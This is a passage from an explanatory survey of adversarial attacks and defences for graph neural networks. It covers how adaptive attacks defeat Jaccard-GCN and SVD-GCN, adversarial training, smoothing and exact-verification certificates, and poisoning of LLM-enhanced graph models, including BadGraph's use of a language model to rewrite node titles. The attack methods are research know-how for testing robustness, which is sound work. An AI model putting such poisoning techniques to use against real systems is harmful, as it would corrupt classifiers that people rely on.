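is at or below a threshold. This works against attacks that link very dissimilar nodes. But suppose that the threshold is 0.01 and two papers on different subjects have 20 words each, with one in common. Their similarity is 1/39, or 0.026, so the filter keeps a link between them. The attacker only has to search among such pairs. A higher threshold would block more of them, but would also remove more genuine citations. The researchers needed about half an hour to build a first working attack.

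SVD-GCN was harder to break. Its designers had noticed that Nettack mostly changes the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, so they kept only the $r$ strongest patterns in it:

$$A\approx\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k u_kv_k^\top,$$

where each $u_kv_k^\top$ is a simple pattern and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. Some false links fit these patterns well. Take a graph in which one hub has links to 100 other nodes and there are no other links. Two patterns are enough to reproduce it exactly. If an attacker links a new node to the hub, two patterns still reproduce the whole graph, so the false link survives at full strength. If the attacker instead links two of the outer nodes, the approximation keeps only about 2% of that link.

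The gradient of this approximation is unstable, which makes ordinary gradient attacks weak. The researchers replaced it during the search with a fixed weight for each possible change,

$$w_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the patterns that the defence keeps. The weight is high when a link between $i$ and $j$ is likely to survive. They then tested the altered graph on the complete, unmodified defence.

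Changing 2% of Cora-ML's links, or about 100, reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The most effective changes linked nodes to well-connected ones, whereas Nettack tends to link them to poorly connected nodes when it attacks an ordinary GCN. SVD-GCN was designed on the mistaken assumption that all harmful links follow Nettack's pattern.

### Adversarial training

Early studies reported that training on graphs with attacked links made graph networks more robust, but their tests had several flaws.

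The most basic flaw was that the test nodes were in the training graph, so a network could seem robust just by memorising that graph. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, some of the reported gains came from additions such as self-training, in which a network's own predictions serve as labels for unlabelled nodes. These extra labels can help even if nobody attacks the graph during training.

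Adversarial training protects predictions for graphs close to the one it starts from. After a poisoning attack, that starting graph already contains the attacker's changes, so the training could reinforce them.

Some methods avoid searching over links by changing the numbers inside the network. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, justify this by showing that a change to the links, $\Delta_A$, acts on the first layer as a change to its output:

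$$(A+\Delta_A)XW=AXW+\Delta_AXW.$$

The two kinds of training are not equivalent, even though the algebra is right, because their budgets differ. Suppose a node and its three neighbours all have the value 1, and the network averages them. Adding one neighbour with the value −1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.6. Training that allows changes of at most 0.1 to the average never covers this attack. Raising the limit to 0.4 covers it, but also covers many changes that no single link could cause.

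*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* corrected the procedure by keeping the test nodes out of training, limiting the changes at each node as well as in the whole graph, and using more flexible networks. A GCN's link weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has, so training can't reduce them. The paper instead trained networks that learn how much weight to give to information from nodes at each distance. With these changes, adversarial training became one of the strongest defences against altered links.

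Adversarial training can work on graphs as it does on images, but the network must be able to change how it uses each node's neighbours. The attack budget also matters, because training against too many changes per node would encourage over-robustness.

### What a certificate bounds

Let $s_c(G')$ be the score of class $c$ for a given node in the graph $G'$, and let $Q(G)$ be the set of all graphs that the attacker may produce from $G$. If the network originally predicts class $c$, its worst-case margin is

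$$m=\min_{G'\in Q(G)}\Big[s_c(G')-\max_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}(G')\Big].$$

The prediction is safe if $m$ is above zero. Attacks give only an upper bound on $m$, but a certificate needs a lower bound. Given enough time, exact methods always determine whether the prediction can change. Approximate methods are faster but sometimes reach no answer.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. Its guarantee applies to the result of the vote rather than to a single prediction. For images, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the correct label gets a share $p > 1/2$ of the votes, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

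Gaussian noise makes no sense for a link, which is either present or absent. In 2020 Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann adapted randomized smoothing to graphs by randomly removing and adding links, with a separate probability for each. The probabilities must differ because few pairs of nodes in a graph are linked. Giving each of the 3.7 million pairs of nodes in the Cora graph a 1% chance of changing would add about 37,000 false links to the 5,429 real ones.

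Suppose we make random copies of a graph, removing each existing link with a 60% chance and adding each missing one with a 0.1% chance, and the network labels 95% of the copies correctly. If an attacker adds one link to the graph, it remains in 40% of the copies. Even if the network mislabels all of those and, as before, 5% of the rest, the correct label still has a 57% majority. If the attacker adds two links, at least one remains in 64% of the copies, so the correct label could lose its majority and the guarantee fails.

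In this example, removing links is less dangerous than adding them. Each real link is already missing from 60% of the copies, so removing it for good can multiply the share of errors by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67. In the worst case, the share rises from 5% to 8% after one removal, 14% after two, 23% after three and 39% after four, and passes one half only at the fifth. The vote therefore withstands four removals but only one addition, although attackers usually do more damage by adding links.

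Smoothing works with any type of network, because it uses only the predicted labels. But it estimates the vote from a sample, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The noise also removes useful links, which can lower accuracy on unattacked graphs.

### What exact verification can handle

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) checks a prediction without sampling. Its program, GNNev, uses a 0-or-1 variable for each link the attacker may change. It writes the attacker's budget and the network's arithmetic as constraints, then uses a solver to search for a permitted graph in which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If the solver proves that no such graph exists, the prediction is robust.

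GNNev saves time by first working out the range of every value in the network. If a node averages neighbours with the values 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker may remove one of them, the average stays between 1.5 and 2.5. GNNev then checks the last layer using only these ranges, and adds earlier layers if that isn't enough for a proof.

The method handles GraphSAGE networks that take the sum, maximum or mean of the neighbours' values. The tested networks had three layers, with 32 values per node in the hidden layers, and each check was limited to five minutes on one processor core. The largest graph, a network of Yelp reviews, has 45,954 nodes. Only nodes within three steps can affect a prediction, so the size of that neighbourhood matters more than the size of the graph. The researchers chose Yelp nodes with at most 200 others in that range.

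On Cora, when the attacker could remove any two links, about 72% of predictions were provably robust in the network with sum aggregation, but only 44% in the one with mean aggregation. The two networks were almost equally accurate on clean data. This is further evidence that averaging is fragile, and because the robustness is proved, it does not depend on how good an attack is.

Added links are harder to cover because there are so many possibilities. For node classification, the researchers let the attacker choose only from a list containing one randomly selected new link per node. The proofs are exact for that list, but they don't cover an attacker who can link a node to any other node.

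Whole-graph classification is also harder to verify, since every node can affect the prediction. On ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs with about 33 nodes each, GNNev finished 495 of 600 checks when the attacker could remove two links, but only 152 when it could remove five. Each check compared the predicted class with just one other class, which is easier than comparing it with all the others.

GNNev can also check changes to a node's features. These may be more realistic, since a fraudster could change their own username far more easily than remove other people's links. In a set of Amazon accounts used for fraud detection, changing only the username-length feature, to a value between 1 and 10, could alter the prediction for 29.1% of the tested accounts.

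### Graph networks with language-model features

In many graphs, each node has text attached, such as a paper's title and abstract. Older graph networks mostly use word counts or similar features. Newer ones use a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, then combine each node's list with its neighbours' lists.

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight such language-model methods with three graph networks. The attackers could see the graph, the texts and some labels, but not the model. The table shows GCN accuracy with older features and with TAPE, a method in which GPT-3.5 explains each text and suggests a class before a smaller language model produces the numbers. Metattack changed 20% of the links:

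| Data set | Older features, no attack | Older features, Metattack | TAPE, no attack | TAPE, Metattack | TAPE, Metattack and replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.6% | 81.7% | 78.0% | 77.4% |
| PubMed | 86.2% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| Amazon products | 66.0% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Computer science papers from 2023 onwards | 57.7% | 51.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 69.7% |

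TAPE was more accurate under attack and lost less accuracy. One likely reason is that its features already separate the classes well, so the network depends less on links. Features from LLaMA-2, however, did not help the GCN on PubMed, where its accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below the result for the older features.

Language models may have seen the older data sets during their own training. To test how much this matters, Ma and colleagues mixed test texts into the training data of one language model, E5-Large. Adding more test texts raised accuracy under attack but hardly changed the share of accuracy lost. The advantage over older features remained even when the training data contained no test texts, so leakage doesn't explain the whole benefit.

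Changing the training texts as well as the links usually lowered accuracy only slightly more than changing the links alone. The largest extra drop came from rewriting whole sentences, which reduced accuracy with E5-Large on PubMed from 84.7% to 77.1%.

Ma and colleagues also tested a defence that removes links between nodes with dissimilar language-model features. On PubMed, it raised TAPE's accuracy under Metattack from 84.9% to 94.2%, higher than TAPE's accuracy on the clean graph. But the defence follows the same principle as Jaccard-GCN, and the attackers did not know the defence was in use. An adaptive attacker could link papers on different subjects that the language model represents similarly, so the result is not yet good evidence of robustness.

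BadGraph, the attack in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), changes links and text together after training. It picks a very different node, links the target to it, and removes one of the target's existing links. A language model then rewrites the target's title to include a keyword from the other node's subject. On Cora, this was far more damaging than changing only the links or only the text:

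| Classifier | No attack | Links only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with word frequencies | 85.5% | 78.7% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| GCN with features from SBERT, a small language model | 87.1% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| GCN with TAPE | 89.7% | 80.9% | 85.9% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model that reads the graph as text | 71.9% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

The attack works best when the new link and the new title point to the same class. When the researchers made them point to different nodes, the GCN with SBERT features kept 63.9% accuracy, compared with 56.0% when they were coordinated. The text attacks that Ma and colleagues added to Metattack were not coordinated with the links in this way, which may partly explain why they had so little effect.

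Results on larger graphs depended heavily on the model. With TAPE features on OGBN-Arxiv, a set of computer science papers, BadGraph reduced a GIN's accuracy from 77.7% to 25.2% but a GCN's only from 70.2% to 66.1%. On OGBN-Products, a graph of Amazon products, the GCN's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 75.7%.

BadGraph's instructions are to write a title that fits the other class. A person who saw only the new title might reasonably choose that class too, so some of the apparent errors may be correct for the new title. This affects the text-only and combined results most. Measuring robustness here would require people to label the rewritten titles without seeing the originals.

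### Lessons that transfer and lessons that don't

| Lesson from image models | On graphs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test defences with adaptive attacks | Transfers | Adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores of seven defences by 40% on average in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* |
| Use more than one kind of attack | Transfers | The gradient-free attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues found failures that gradient attacks missed |
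| Filters for suspicious inputs fail once attackers know about them | Transfers | Attackers got past both Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN |
| Attacks made on one model work on others | Transfers in part | Nettack transferred to several undefended models, but attacks designed for a particular defence were nearly always stronger |
| Adversarial training improves robustness | Transfers in part | It works with separate test nodes, limits at each node and networks that can learn how to use neighbours |
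| Certificates can rule out every permitted attack | Transfers in part | *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* covers removed links in small neighbourhoods, but only short lists of new links |
| More training data improves robustness | Transfers in part | Larger training sets helped GCNs on Cora under Metattack, but the evidence is limited |
| A small budget leaves the right answer unchanged | Fails | In the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues, three added links changed the most likely class of 47% of nodes when features were weak |
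| Robustness costs accuracy | Fails in the tests so far | The more accurate of the seven defences and the GCN also tended to be more robust to changed links |
| Networks rely on predictive patterns that people do not see | Untested | A direct test would train new networks on attacked graphs with the wrong labels |
| Overlapping features make networks easier to attack | Untested | Pertl and colleagues measured overlap in graph networks, but not its effect on attacks |
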